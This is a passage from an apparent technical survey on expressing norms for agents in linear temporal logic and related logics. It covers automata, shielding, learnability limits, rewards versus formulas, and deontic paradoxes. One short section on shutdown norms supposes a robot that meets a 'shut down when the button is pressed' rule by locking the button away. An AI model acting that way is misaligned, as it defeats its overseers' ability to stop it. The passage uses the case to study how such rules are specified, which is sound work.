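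| q2, satisfied | (c, q2) | (A, q2) | (B, q2) |
| q3, broken | (c, q3) | (A, q3) | (B, q3) |

The corridor now appears as four states, so the robot can act differently in each. A policy that enters A from (c, q0) and B from (c, q1) is certain to comply, whatever it does afterwards. To follow this policy, the robot only has to update the automaton's state after each move.

### Finding where to stay

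In larger problems, outcomes depend on chance and a norm may require something to happen repeatedly, so a planner looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some permitted actions for each, where an agent using only these actions never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, the states that an agent visits infinitely often form an end component.

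An end component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often would make the automaton accept. For Büchi acceptance, it must contain an accepting state. For Rabin acceptance, it must contain no Fin states and at least one Inf state from the same pair.

The corridor example has three end components that are not part of a larger one. The three q2 states form one, which is accepting, and the three q3 states form another, which is not. The third consists of (c, q1) and (A, q1), where the robot goes in and out of A forever. It is not accepting either, because the robot never visits B.

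An agent can enter an accepting end component and still fail to satisfy the formula, depending on how it acts there. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must visit the second of two states infinitely often. The two states together form an accepting end component, but the agent can stay in the first forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this problem by giving every permitted action a positive probability, so that the agent keeps returning to every state in the component.

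The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let v(z) be this probability from product state z. It is 1 inside accepting end components, and elsewhere it is the value for the best action:

v(z) = maxₐ Σ T×(z, a, z′) v(z′)

As with the law for F, this equation can have several solutions. The q3 states lead only to each other, so any constant value would fit them, but the right value is 0. A planner finds the smallest solution with a linear program that minimizes the sum of the values, where each state's value must be at least 0 and at least the value of every action available there.

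Suppose a faulty door sends the robot into B one time in ten when it heads for A. From (c, q0), heading for A succeeds with probability 0.9 and heading for B always fails, so the highest probability of success any policy can achieve is v(c, q0) = 0.9.

An agent that always chooses an action with the highest value may still fail to satisfy the formula. If the door works, going to B from (c, q1) and going back to A both lead to states with value 1. A robot that always chose A would stay in states with value 1 forever and never comply. Giving both actions a positive probability solves this problem too, though it causes some delay.

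If the norms conflict so badly that v is 0 at the start, all policies tie, and the agent needs some way to set norms aside.

### The cost of ten or twenty norms

As Perez and colleagues note, computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product. But the product can be enormous, because the smallest deterministic automaton for a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. At n = 5, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is already 4.3 billion.

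Theorists have established how hard the main problems are in the worst case:

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Does any trace satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| Model checking | Does every path of this system satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Synthesis against an adversary | Is there a strategy that satisfies it whatever the surroundings do? | 2EXPTIME-complete |

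Sistla and Clarke proved in the 1980s that satisfiability and model checking for LTL are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it requires doubly exponential time in the worst case. Synthesis for LTLf is no easier in the worst case.

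Everyday norms are far from the worst case, and most of the rules tabulated earlier need only two or three automaton states each. The number of norms and whether they need memory matter more, because the automaton for a compliance specification has to track all the norms at once. The table shows how many states this automaton needs if every norm has its own propositions.

| Kind of norm | Ten norms | Twenty norms |
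|---|---|---|
| Never do p: G ¬p | 2 | 2 |
| No p before q: ¬p W q | 1,025 | 1,048,577 |
| Answer within 100 steps | about 10²⁰ | about 10⁴⁰ |

Standing prohibitions can share two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". Each precedence norm doubles the number of states without a violation, since its awaited event either has or has not happened. Ten such norms give 2¹⁰ of these states, plus one for "violated". A norm with a deadline of 100 steps needs 101 states to record how long the oldest request has waited, and the counts for separate norms multiply.

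For a robot with 10,000 states and ten precedence norms, the product has up to about 10 million states, which a computer can handle. With twenty such norms, it has up to about 10 billion. Many of these states may never occur, and a planner can wait to build each one until it reaches it. Still, a designer with twenty norms should write as many of them as possible as standing prohibitions and avoid long deadlines counted in steps.

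### Shielding

Agents usually have some goal besides obeying norms, such as delivering as many parcels as possible, and often learn to achieve it by trial and error. A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that would make a safety violation unavoidable or too likely. It works like a guard with a list of bad states, which a planner draws up from the product:

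1. Mark every product state in which the agent has violated the norm as bad.
2. Also mark any state in which every action might lead to a bad state. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. While the agent runs, block every action that might lead to a bad state.

In the corridor example with a working door, the safety part of the norm is ¬B W A. The shield blocks one action, entering B from (c, q0), and allows all others. It does not make the robot visit B later, because F B is a liveness property.

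With the faulty door, heading for A might take the robot into B, so even the start state is bad. The designer can instead set a threshold for the risk of a violation. For each action, the planner computes the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could achieve after taking it, and the shield blocks the action if that probability exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.15 allows heading for A, which has a risk of 0.1, and blocks heading for B.

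Such a threshold limits the risk of each decision but not of the whole run. Suppose a robot has a 1% risk of an accident each time it crosses a road, and could always choose not to cross again. A shield with a 2% threshold permits every crossing. After 100 crossings, the probability of at least one accident is 63%.

In 2015, Wen and colleagues developed a forerunner of shielding for agents that don't know in advance how their performance will be scored. Their method first computes a permissive strategy, which allows many ways of satisfying the formula whatever an adversary does. The agent then learns by trial and error which allowed actions score highest, while complying with the formula. The resulting strategy is compliant, but it is guaranteed to be the best compliant strategy only for some kinds of formula.

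In one of their examples, an agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in one state and nothing in another, which the norm requires it to visit eventually. The agent always earns more by delaying the visit another step, but it breaks the norm if it delays forever, so no strategy with finite memory is best.

Like a guard, a shield needs a correct model of what each action can lead to. If it uses a threshold, it also needs the probabilities of those outcomes.

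### When the probabilities are unknown

A robot in a new building may know its possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities, which it can estimate by trying actions. Ideally, its learning method would have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. After a certain number of tries, the method must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of tries may depend on the formula, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

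Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such a guarantee is possible only for finitary formulas. A formula is finitary if its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. "No damage in the first 100 steps" is finitary. None of the eight everyday rules in the earlier table is finitary, not even "never damage the furniture".

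The proof uses two environments that a learner may be unable to tell apart. For example, a robot might have two levers and the norm F docked. In the first environment, each pull of the left lever has a small probability p of opening the way to the dock, and each pull of the right lever has the same probability of dropping the robot into a pit it can't leave. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment, the levers are swapped.

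A robot that always pulls the correct lever docks with probability 1. For any policy, the probabilities of docking in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both. Until a pull has some effect, both environments look the same and the learner can only guess. The probability that N pulls all have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 if p is small enough. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

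N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this requires at least 161 tries if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be even smaller, no fixed number of tries is enough.

The argument extends to every formula that isn't finitary, because each has a loop that the agent can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied. For G ¬damage, the loop consists of harmless steps. Repeating them forever satisfies the formula, but damage can still occur after any finite number of them. Yang and colleagues choose the labels in the two environments so that satisfying the formula again depends on picking the correct lever. The result holds even if the learner can test any action in any state without travelling there.

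Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved the impossibility for safety properties. Their proof uses the fact that a tiny change in the probability of an event can greatly change the probability of satisfying such a property. Suppose a robot can settle in either of two rooms. One is safe, and in the other the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something at each step. If it stays in the second room forever, it will break something with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying G ¬damage is 0, compared with 1 in the safe room. But 10,000 steps in the second room pass without damage 99% of the time, so a learner is unlikely to notice the difference.

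Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms. On a problem like the one with the levers, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowed up to 100,000 tries. Given enough tries, the algorithm they report on in most detail found a nearly optimal policy with high probability at every value of p, but it needed far more tries when p was small. A designer who doesn't know p therefore cannot tell when the algorithms have had enough tries.

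The impossibility depends on the infinite horizon. If the robot will run for only 10,000 steps, the designer can require no damage during those steps. That norm is finitary and therefore learnable. Both rooms then satisfy it with probability at least 99%, so mistaking one room for the other makes little difference.

### Ways round the impossibility result

A guarantee becomes possible if the designer knows something about the environment's transition probabilities. Perez and colleagues use the ε-recurrence time, T. For a given policy, this is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a path has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited every state in that set at least twice. T is the largest such number over all policies that depend only on the current product state. After T steps, what the robot has been doing is a good guide to what it will do forever.

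Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat an action in a given state as unknown until the agent has tried it k times, and assume that unknown actions lead to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy under this assumption.
3. Follow it for T steps from the start and record what happens.
4. Repeat until the agent can no longer reach an unknown action within T steps.

The optimistic assumption makes the agent try actions it knows little about. Perez and colleagues prove that, for a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the number of tries is polynomial in T and the other quantities.

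They tested the algorithm on a small grid where an agent had to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. With these values, their formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best, but every policy they saw the algorithm return was optimal. On a second problem, a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

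The designer also has to know T. The smallest transition probability may be easier to find out, and Perez and colleagues use it to give an upper bound for T. For the grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

Without any such knowledge, an agent can still learn an optimal policy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this by turning the formula into rewards and solving a series of ordinary reward problems. At stage k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Every learned policy is therefore optimal from some stage on, but there is no way to tell when that stage has been reached.

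A third approach replaces the formula with an easier objective that approximates it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces it to Sadigh and colleagues, who in 2014 used Rabin automata to reward an agent. In 2019 Hahn and colleagues found cases where that translation was wrong and proposed a better one. In their version, each time the automaton reaches an accepting state, the run ends with probability 1 − λ and counts as a success. A path that visits accepting states forever therefore succeeds with probability 1, while a path that visits them only n times succeeds with probability 1 − λⁿ.

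If λ is close enough to 1, the best policy for this objective is also the best for the formula. But with λ = 0.99, a path that visits accepting states 500 times and then stops visiting them still succeeds with probability 99.3%, although it violates the norm. Alur and colleagues point out that the λ needed depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and that in practice people choose a high value.

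More recent work, including *PlatoLTL*, has focused on agents that can follow many formulas. DeepLTL (2025) trains a single agent to follow sequences of label sets that lead to an automaton's accepting loops. In simulated environments, the agent satisfied formulas that were not in its training, and did so more often than earlier methods. The impossibility result also applies to these methods, so for a norm such as G ¬damage in an unknown environment, a designer has to rely on the agent's test results.

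## What can LTL state that a reward cannot, and what can it not state?

Most learning agents are trained with rewards instead of formulas, and they try to maximize their total reward. An infinite run could have an infinite total, so designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If designers could always find rewards that make an agent obey its norms, they would have less need for LTL.

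### The corridor robot with rewards

Take the robot that must visit room A first and room B at some later time. Suppose its designer can attach any rewards to its moves between the corridor and the rooms. A visit to a room takes two steps, one in and one out. Let a be the discounted reward for one visit to A, and b the same for B. If the robot's visits bring x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, each equal to a or b, its total is

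x₀ + γ²x₁ + γ⁴x₂ + …

There are three cases:

- If a > b, the total is largest when every visit is to A. The robot never enters B and violates the norm.
- If b > a, the total is largest when every visit is to B. The robot enters B first and violates the norm.
- If a = b, all policies have the same total, so the rewards give the robot no reason to comply.

No reward function on these states works, because entering B brings the same reward whether or not the robot has been to A. More generally, when there are finitely many states and actions and rewards are discounted, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. The corridor robot has only two such policies, and both violate the norm.

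Averaging the rewards over the whole run doesn't help, because a robot that visits A, then B, and then only A has the same long-run average as one that visits only A. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that fills up once and then drives forever has the same average as one that never fills up.

### Rewards with a memory

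The designer can instead attach rewards to the product states. If the robot earns 1 when the automaton moves from "B still to come" to "satisfied", the best policy is to enter A and then B straight away. A reward machine also works, because its own state records what the robot has done.

This works in the corridor, but discounting can favor a fast, risky option over a slow, certain one. Suppose a robot must eventually dock (F docked) and earns 1 when it does. It can jump off a ledge, which takes it to the dock in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it. Or it can wait for a lift, which comes with probability 0.001 at each step and takes it straight to the dock. Waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1. But with γ = 0.99, the expected total is 0.9 for jumping and only 0.09 for waiting, so the robot jumps.

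Raising γ to 0.9999 gives waiting a total of 0.91, which is just enough. If the lift comes with probability 0.0001, however, the total drops to 0.50 and the robot jumps again. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. Their argument, applied to the robot, goes as follows:

1. The rewards must favour docking at once over never docking.
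2. A discounted total depends mainly on the early steps, so docking after a very long wait brings almost the same total as never docking.
3. If the lift is slow enough, the rewards therefore favour a slightly risky jump over a certain but late success.

Using the long-run average reward avoids this problem. If a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot docks, the average is 1 however late the robot docks, and 0 if it never does. For G ¬damage, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first damage and 0 afterwards. In both cases the expected average equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

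The formula G F docked requires the robot to dock again and again, which is hard to capture with an average reward. A robot that docks once every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward may be almost the same as that of a robot that never docks. Alur and colleagues show that no reward machine whose only input is the labels works for this formula in every environment. They leave open whether a machine built for a particular environment could work.

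The 2024 paper with the petrol station shows that it can, for every LTL formula. In the simpler version of the construction, the designer looks for accepting end components in which each product state has only one permitted action, and the machine rewards the agent for settling in one of them. A robot whose loop is so long that it docks only once in a thousand steps can therefore earn the full average reward.

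The reward machine this translation produces is built for one set of states and actions, so a robot that moves to another building needs a new machine, while the formula stays the same. The guarantee also covers only policies with the highest possible average reward, and learning algorithms often don't find one. For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of the kind they study can ensure that a policy with a nearly optimal total reward also has a nearly optimal probability of satisfying a safety property.

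### Learning without restarts

Many training methods reset the agent to its starting state after each attempt, but an agent that learns during a single uninterrupted life gets no reset. If the corridor robot enters B first, the automaton stays in "broken" forever, and the robot cannot practise the norm again.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, solve this problem for absolute liveness properties. A satisfiable formula φ expresses such a property if it is equivalent to F φ, which means that a run that satisfies φ still does so after any finite beginning is added to it. With their reward machine, the agent can always reach every useful part of the product, provided that it can get from any state of its environment to any other. The agent can also pursue a second goal, such as delivering many parcels,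 by choosing among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula. In their tests, the method reliably found optimal policies without restarts, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

The cleaning rule, G F ¬mess, belongs to this class, but many norms do not. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using F φ when φ is outside the class. For "never damage the furniture" this gives F G ¬damage, which allows a robot to damage the furniture any finite number of times. For the corridor norm it gives F(A ∧ F B), which allows the robot to enter B first, as long as it later visits A and then B again. Replacing φ with F φ is reasonable for a task the agent may retry, but it weakens prohibitions and rules about order.

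### Comparisons of formalisms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked more generally what rewards on an environment's own states can express. They found tasks that no such reward captures in each of the three kinds they considered: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite courses of action.

One of their examples amounts to the following. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and must leave the light on in exactly one of them, no matter which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then leaving the light on and switching it off are both optimal in each room. Leaving both lights on is therefore optimal too. In LTL, with "light" true when the robot leaves the light on, the rule is

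(G(room1 → light) ∧ G(room2 → ¬light)) ∨ (G(room1 → ¬light) ∧ G(room2 → light))

A designer who only wants the robot to comply can reward it for using the light in room 1. The reward's only shortcoming is that it does not leave the choice open. The corridor norm is a stronger example because no reward defined on the original states makes the robot comply.

In another of the counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. LTL cannot distinguish these policies either, because they produce the same traces.

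Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

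Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, including LTL, discounted rewards, reward machines with discounting, and limit averages. They asked which rankings of policies each could produce, and considered only policies that depend on the current state. LTL and limit averages turned out to be incomparable with each other and with the discounted formalisms:

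- **LTL can rank policies in ways that discounted rewards cannot.** A small change in a policy changes its discounted total only slightly, but can completely change its probability of satisfying a formula. The corridor robot's probability of complying, for example, drops from almost 1 to 0 when it goes from almost always entering A to always entering A. No discounted reward can produce this ranking, even with a reward machine.
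- **Discounted rewards and limit averages can rank policies in ways that LTL cannot.** If nothing is left to chance, a policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so LTL can only sort policies into two groups. It cannot rank three routes as good, better and best.
- **LTL and discounted rewards can use early events that limit averages ignore.** Two policies that differ only in their first few steps have the same long-run average.

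Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything these can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those is practical to optimise in general. Their results concern rankings of all policies, so they don't contradict the 2024 translation, which preserves only the best policies and lets rewards depend on memory.

### Rules that people can read

Kasenberg and Scheutz also prefer formulas for reasons unrelated to expressive power. They argue that representations of norms should depend on context, because not all norms apply everywhere. The representations should also be communicable, because an agent blamed for something has to justify itself by referring to norms. And they should be learnable, if possible from a single instruction in ordinary language, because designers cannot supply every norm in advance.

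The condition in G(stop → X still) specifies when the norm applies, a person can read the formula, and a designer can add it to a list without changing the other norms. A table of rewards has no separate entry for this rule, and the effect of any one reward on behaviour depends on all the others. The advantage over reward machines is smaller, because a person can inspect their states and transitions. A readable formula also doesn't make the agent's behaviour easy to explain, because the policy the agent learns from it may be as opaque as any other.

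A designer can also combine a reward with norms. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot that is rewarded for finishing three jobs quickly: reminding someone to take her medication, helping her shower and making breakfast. Separate norms cover matters such as the order of the jobs, with an exception for fasting days, and allow her to linger over her coffee. The robot looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that obey the norms, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many seconds of delay should count the same as breaking a norm.

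### Norms that LTL cannot express

Each norm in this table needs something that LTL lacks. The middle column names a logic that provides it.

| Norm | Logic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Take a reading at every second step | Linear dynamic logic | [(true; true)*] reading |
| It must always remain possible to shut the robot down | CTL, a branching-time logic | AG EF off |
| Treat like applicants alike | HyperLTL | ∀π ∀π′. alike(π, π′) → G(accept_π ↔ accept_π′) |
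| Be at least 99% likely never to damage anything | PCTL, a probabilistic branching-time logic | P≥0.99(G ¬damage) |
| Report a fire only if you know that there is one | Epistemic temporal logic | G(report → K fire) |
| See to it that the door is closed | Stit logic | [robot stit: closed] |
| After a car cuts in, restore a safe gap within three seconds | Metric temporal logic | G(cutIn → F[0,3] safeGap) |

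### Counting

The norm "take a reading at every second step" requires a reading at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and leaves the robot free at the other positions. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that LTL cannot express this. Consider a trace with readings at the first k steps, no reading at the next step, and readings at every step after that. Wolper showed that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all such traces with k greater than n. But the norm is satisfied if k is odd and violated if k is even, so no LTL formula can express it.

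LTL can express some similar rules. For example, strict alternation, with a reading at every even position and none in between, is reading ∧ G(reading ↔ X ¬reading). Here each label shows whether its position is even, which is no longer true when the robot may take extra readings.

LTL can express exactly the properties of step sequences that first-order logic can, by a version of Kamp's theorem. For finite sequences, the sets definable in this way are the star-free languages, which can be built from single labels by union, complement and joining sequences end to end, without an operator for "any number of repetitions". Grouping steps into blocks of two requires that operator, so LTL cannot express it.

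Linear dynamic logic extends LTL with regular expressions, which can express this kind of counting. In the table, (true; true)* means any even number of steps, and the formula requires a reading after each such number. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete, as for LTL, but the formulas are harder to read. Alternatively, the designer can leave the counting to the labelling function by adding a proposition "even" that switches at every step, and write G(even → reading).

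Neither remedy helps with unlimited counts. The rule "Never have given more answers than you have received requests" requires the agent to remember how many requests are still open, however many there are. No finite automaton can keep an unbounded count, so neither LTL nor linear dynamic logic can express the rule.

### What remains possible

The norm "It must always remain possible to shut the robot down" can be written in CTL as AG EF off, where A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The formula requires that some path lead to "off" from every state the robot can reach, but it doesn't require anyone to shut the robot down.

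LTL cannot express this norm. In one system, a running robot may either keep running or be switched off at each step, so the norm holds. In another, the robot can only keep running, so the norm fails. The second system's only path is also a path of the first, so any LTL formula that holds on all paths of the first system also holds in the second, unlike the norm.

A designer might try G(button → F off) instead, which requires the robot to shut down whenever someone presses the button. A robot can satisfy this formula by locking the button away. AG EF off rules out that robot, but only if the model is accurate. If the model says the button can be pressed when the robot has blocked it, the formula is true of the model even though the robot can't be switched off.

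CTL also has gaps, such as being unable to express F G p. CTL* includes both CTL and LTL, and checking a system against a CTL* formula is still PSPACE-complete. But checking whether a list of norms is satisfiable becomes much harder, because satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*. Switching to rewards doesn't solve the problem either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds limits on how well rewards can express modal tasks like these, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

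### Comparing one path with another

LTL cannot state the norm that an employer must treat like applicants alike if each path of a system records how the employer handles one application. An employer who accepts everyone follows the norm, and so does an employer who rejects everyone. An LTL formula for the norm would therefore have to be true of every accepting path and every rejecting path. It would then also be true of an employer who breaks the norm by accepting one of two equally qualified applicants and rejecting the other.

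Rules that compare paths are called hyperproperties. HyperLTL, introduced in 2014, adds quantifiers over paths to LTL, so that a formula can refer to the decisions on π and π′ together. No algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether it is satisfiable. Checking a finite system against a formula is possible, but the computation required rises steeply each time the formula switches between "for all paths" and "for some path".

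LTL can require an employer to treat applicants of the same type alike if the employer handles all the applicants on one path and the list of applicant types is fixed. For each type k, the designer writes G(typeₖ → accept) ∨ G(typeₖ → ¬accept). Whether LTL can express the norm therefore depends on what a path represents.

### Degrees and probabilities

If an LTL formula forbids breaking chairs, a robot that breaks one chair violates it just as much as a robot that breaks fifty. A reward can distinguish the two by subtracting a point for each broken chair. LTL also cannot state the home-care robot's rule that breakfast should follow the shower "on most days", because whether the rule holds depends on a ratio over the whole run, which an average can measure but a finite automaton cannot.

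An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, so it cannot state "be at least 99% likely never to damage anything", which describes a policy. A planner for LTL can find the highest achievable probability of never damaging anything, but the formula doesn't specify how high is enough. Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that scores each path and compares policies by expected score can express such a threshold with no preference among the policies that meet it. These objectives include both discounted rewards and LTL.

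PCTL puts thresholds into the formula. Makarova and Abbas use it for their norms because they consider it better suited to systems that involve chance. They acknowledge that a threshold can seem arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components. Their method starts with a policy and improves it step by step without violating the norm. It may stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve, even though a much better one exists.

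### Knowing and bringing about

The norm "Report a fire only if you know that there is one" allows a robot that has seen the flames to report a fire, but not one that has only guessed correctly. The two robots may produce the same trace, in which case no LTL formula can distinguish them. Epistemic temporal logic adds an operator K for knowledge. The formula K fire is true if there is a fire in every situation that the robot cannot distinguish from the actual one. The designer has to specify which situations the robot can tell apart.

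"See to it that the door is closed" raises a similar problem. If the wind shuts the door, "closed" becomes true without the robot's help. Adding a proposition for pushing the door doesn't fully solve this, since a door with a spring would have closed anyway. Whether the robot caused the door to close depends on what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, which the path doesn't include. Stit logics, named after "sees to it that", compare the outcomes of the choices open to an agent, so their models must include each agent's choices at every moment.

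Some applications need several extensions at once. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) designed a language for simulated societies where agents react to each other's violations. A tenant can miss the rent several times, and each missed payment may need its own repair or punishment. Their language combines CTL* with operators about the past, clock variables, counting and a stit operator. Each violation has a timestamp, which distinguishes it from other breaches of the same norm. Agents are in violation only if they were responsible.

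### Clock time and motorway rules

LTL can express a time limit only as a number of steps, so a three-second limit at ten steps per second becomes thirty steps. The formula gets long and has to change whenever the sampling rate does. Metric temporal logic instead attaches a time interval to an operator, as in F[0,3] for "within three seconds". In continuous time, satisfiability for the full logic is undecidable. It becomes decidable if the intervals cannot be single points, but it is EXPSPACE-complete, which is still harder than for LTL.

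Traffic law needs time limits of this kind. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic. One rule obliges drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. When another car cuts in, however, the driver behind can't restore the gap instantly. The formalisation therefore suspends the duty for a short time t. Slightly simplified, the rule is

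G((ahead ∧ sameLane ∧ ¬O[0,t] cutIn) → safeGap)

where O[0,t] means "at some time in the last t seconds".

Plain LTL could express this rule if the sampling rate and the number of cars were fixed. Past operators don't let LTL express more properties of a trace when formulas are evaluated at its start, but they can make formulas much shorter. The intervals and past operators mainly keep the rule close to the legal text, so that a lawyer or engineer might be able to check it.

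Much of the legal content is in the propositions. Whether "safeGap" is true depends on both cars' speeds, how hard they can brake and how fast the driver reacts, and a program has to calculate this before it evaluates the formula. The law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason, but it does not give numerical thresholds for hard braking, so the researchers had to choose them.

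Later work formalised other traffic rules in metric temporal logic. Krasowski and Althoff did this for ships at sea in 2021, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did it for road intersections in 2022.

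## Does "always p" mean that p is obligatory?

The motorway formulas contain no symbol for "ought". In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, O p means that p is obligatory. "p is forbidden" is then O ¬p, and "p is permitted", written P p, is ¬O ¬p, which means that there is no duty to avoid p. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. One of its axioms, called D, is O p → P p, which means that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) notes that duties therefore cannot conflict, because O p and O ¬p are never both true.

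Whether O p is true depends on more than what actually happens. In *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), for example, having the door locked is obligatory if the door is locked in all "deontically accessible" situations (roughly, those where people do what they ought to do). The obligation can therefore hold even while the door is actually open.

### Always and ought

G and F are related in the same way as O and P, since G p is ¬F ¬p and O p is ¬P ¬p. Axiom D carries over too, because G p → F p is true of every path. It is therefore tempting to translate "obligatory" as "always" and "permitted" as "eventually". The translation fails in three ways:

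- G p implies p, but O p does not. If "the robot must not damage the furniture" meant G ¬damage, it would be false of any path on which the robot breaks a chair, so on that path there would have been no duty to violate.
- If a robot's warning light happens to stay on for ever, G light is true, but nobody has made the light obligatory.
- A customer who may return a coat within 30 days has this permission even if she keeps the coat, although F return is then false. Conversely, F damage is true of a robot that breaks a chair tomorrow, and it has no permission to do so.

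In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum argue for deontic logic because many constraints on a system describe ideal behavior but can be violated. A specification has to describe both what should happen and what happens after a violation.

### A privacy law and a paradox

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, used the translation to argue that LTL might be unsuitable for real-life norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

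1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Medical information does not count as personal information under this act. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds at once, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 forbade it to collect the medical information, and nothing excuses that. Governatori described the case to about a dozen lawyers, judges and law professors, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

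Section 2 is awkward to write in LTL. The obvious condition for "the prohibition is in force and the company violates it" is G ¬personal ∧ personal, which can never be true. Governatori therefore introduced an operator ⊗ for duties with a compensation. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some step and q holds at that step or later. In ordinary LTL this is G p ∨ F(¬p ∧ F q). With F for permission, the act becomes:

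| Name | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy) | Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it |
| N2 | order → F personal | With a court order, you may collect personal information |
| N3 | G ¬personal → G ¬medical | If you may not collect personal information, you may not collect medical information |
| N4 | F personal → F medical | If you may collect personal information, you may collect medical information |

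The company's trace is {personal, medical}, {destroy}, { }, and so on. N1 is true because the company destroys what it collected, and N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because the company collects personal information, which makes the condition G ¬personal false. Violating section 1 therefore stops section 3 from applying to the company. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of information. All four formulas are true, although the company broke the law.

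According to Governatori, the problem arises because the act tolerates a violation that is compensated. The company's situation is then still legal in a sense, so the violation is permitted under any logic that defines "permitted" as happening in some legal situation. He says that standard deontic logic has the same paradox.

His formulas also give the wrong result in simpler cases. N2 is false if a company obtains a court order and never uses it, as if the order obliged the company to collect information. N1 is false at the start of the trace { }, {order, personal}, { }, …, because there is no order at the first step and the company never destroys the information it collects at the second. Yet the company did nothing wrong, since it had an order when it collected the information.

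### Sorting the runs

In their 2016 reply, Alechina and colleagues agree that the translation fails, but deny that this shows anything about LTL in general. They leave out permission and write one formula for each kind of run. In slightly simplified form, these are:

- **Fully compliant:** G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)
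- **Violating:** F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))

On a weakly compliant run, the company collects personal information illegally at least once but always destroys it eventually, and never collects medical information illegally.

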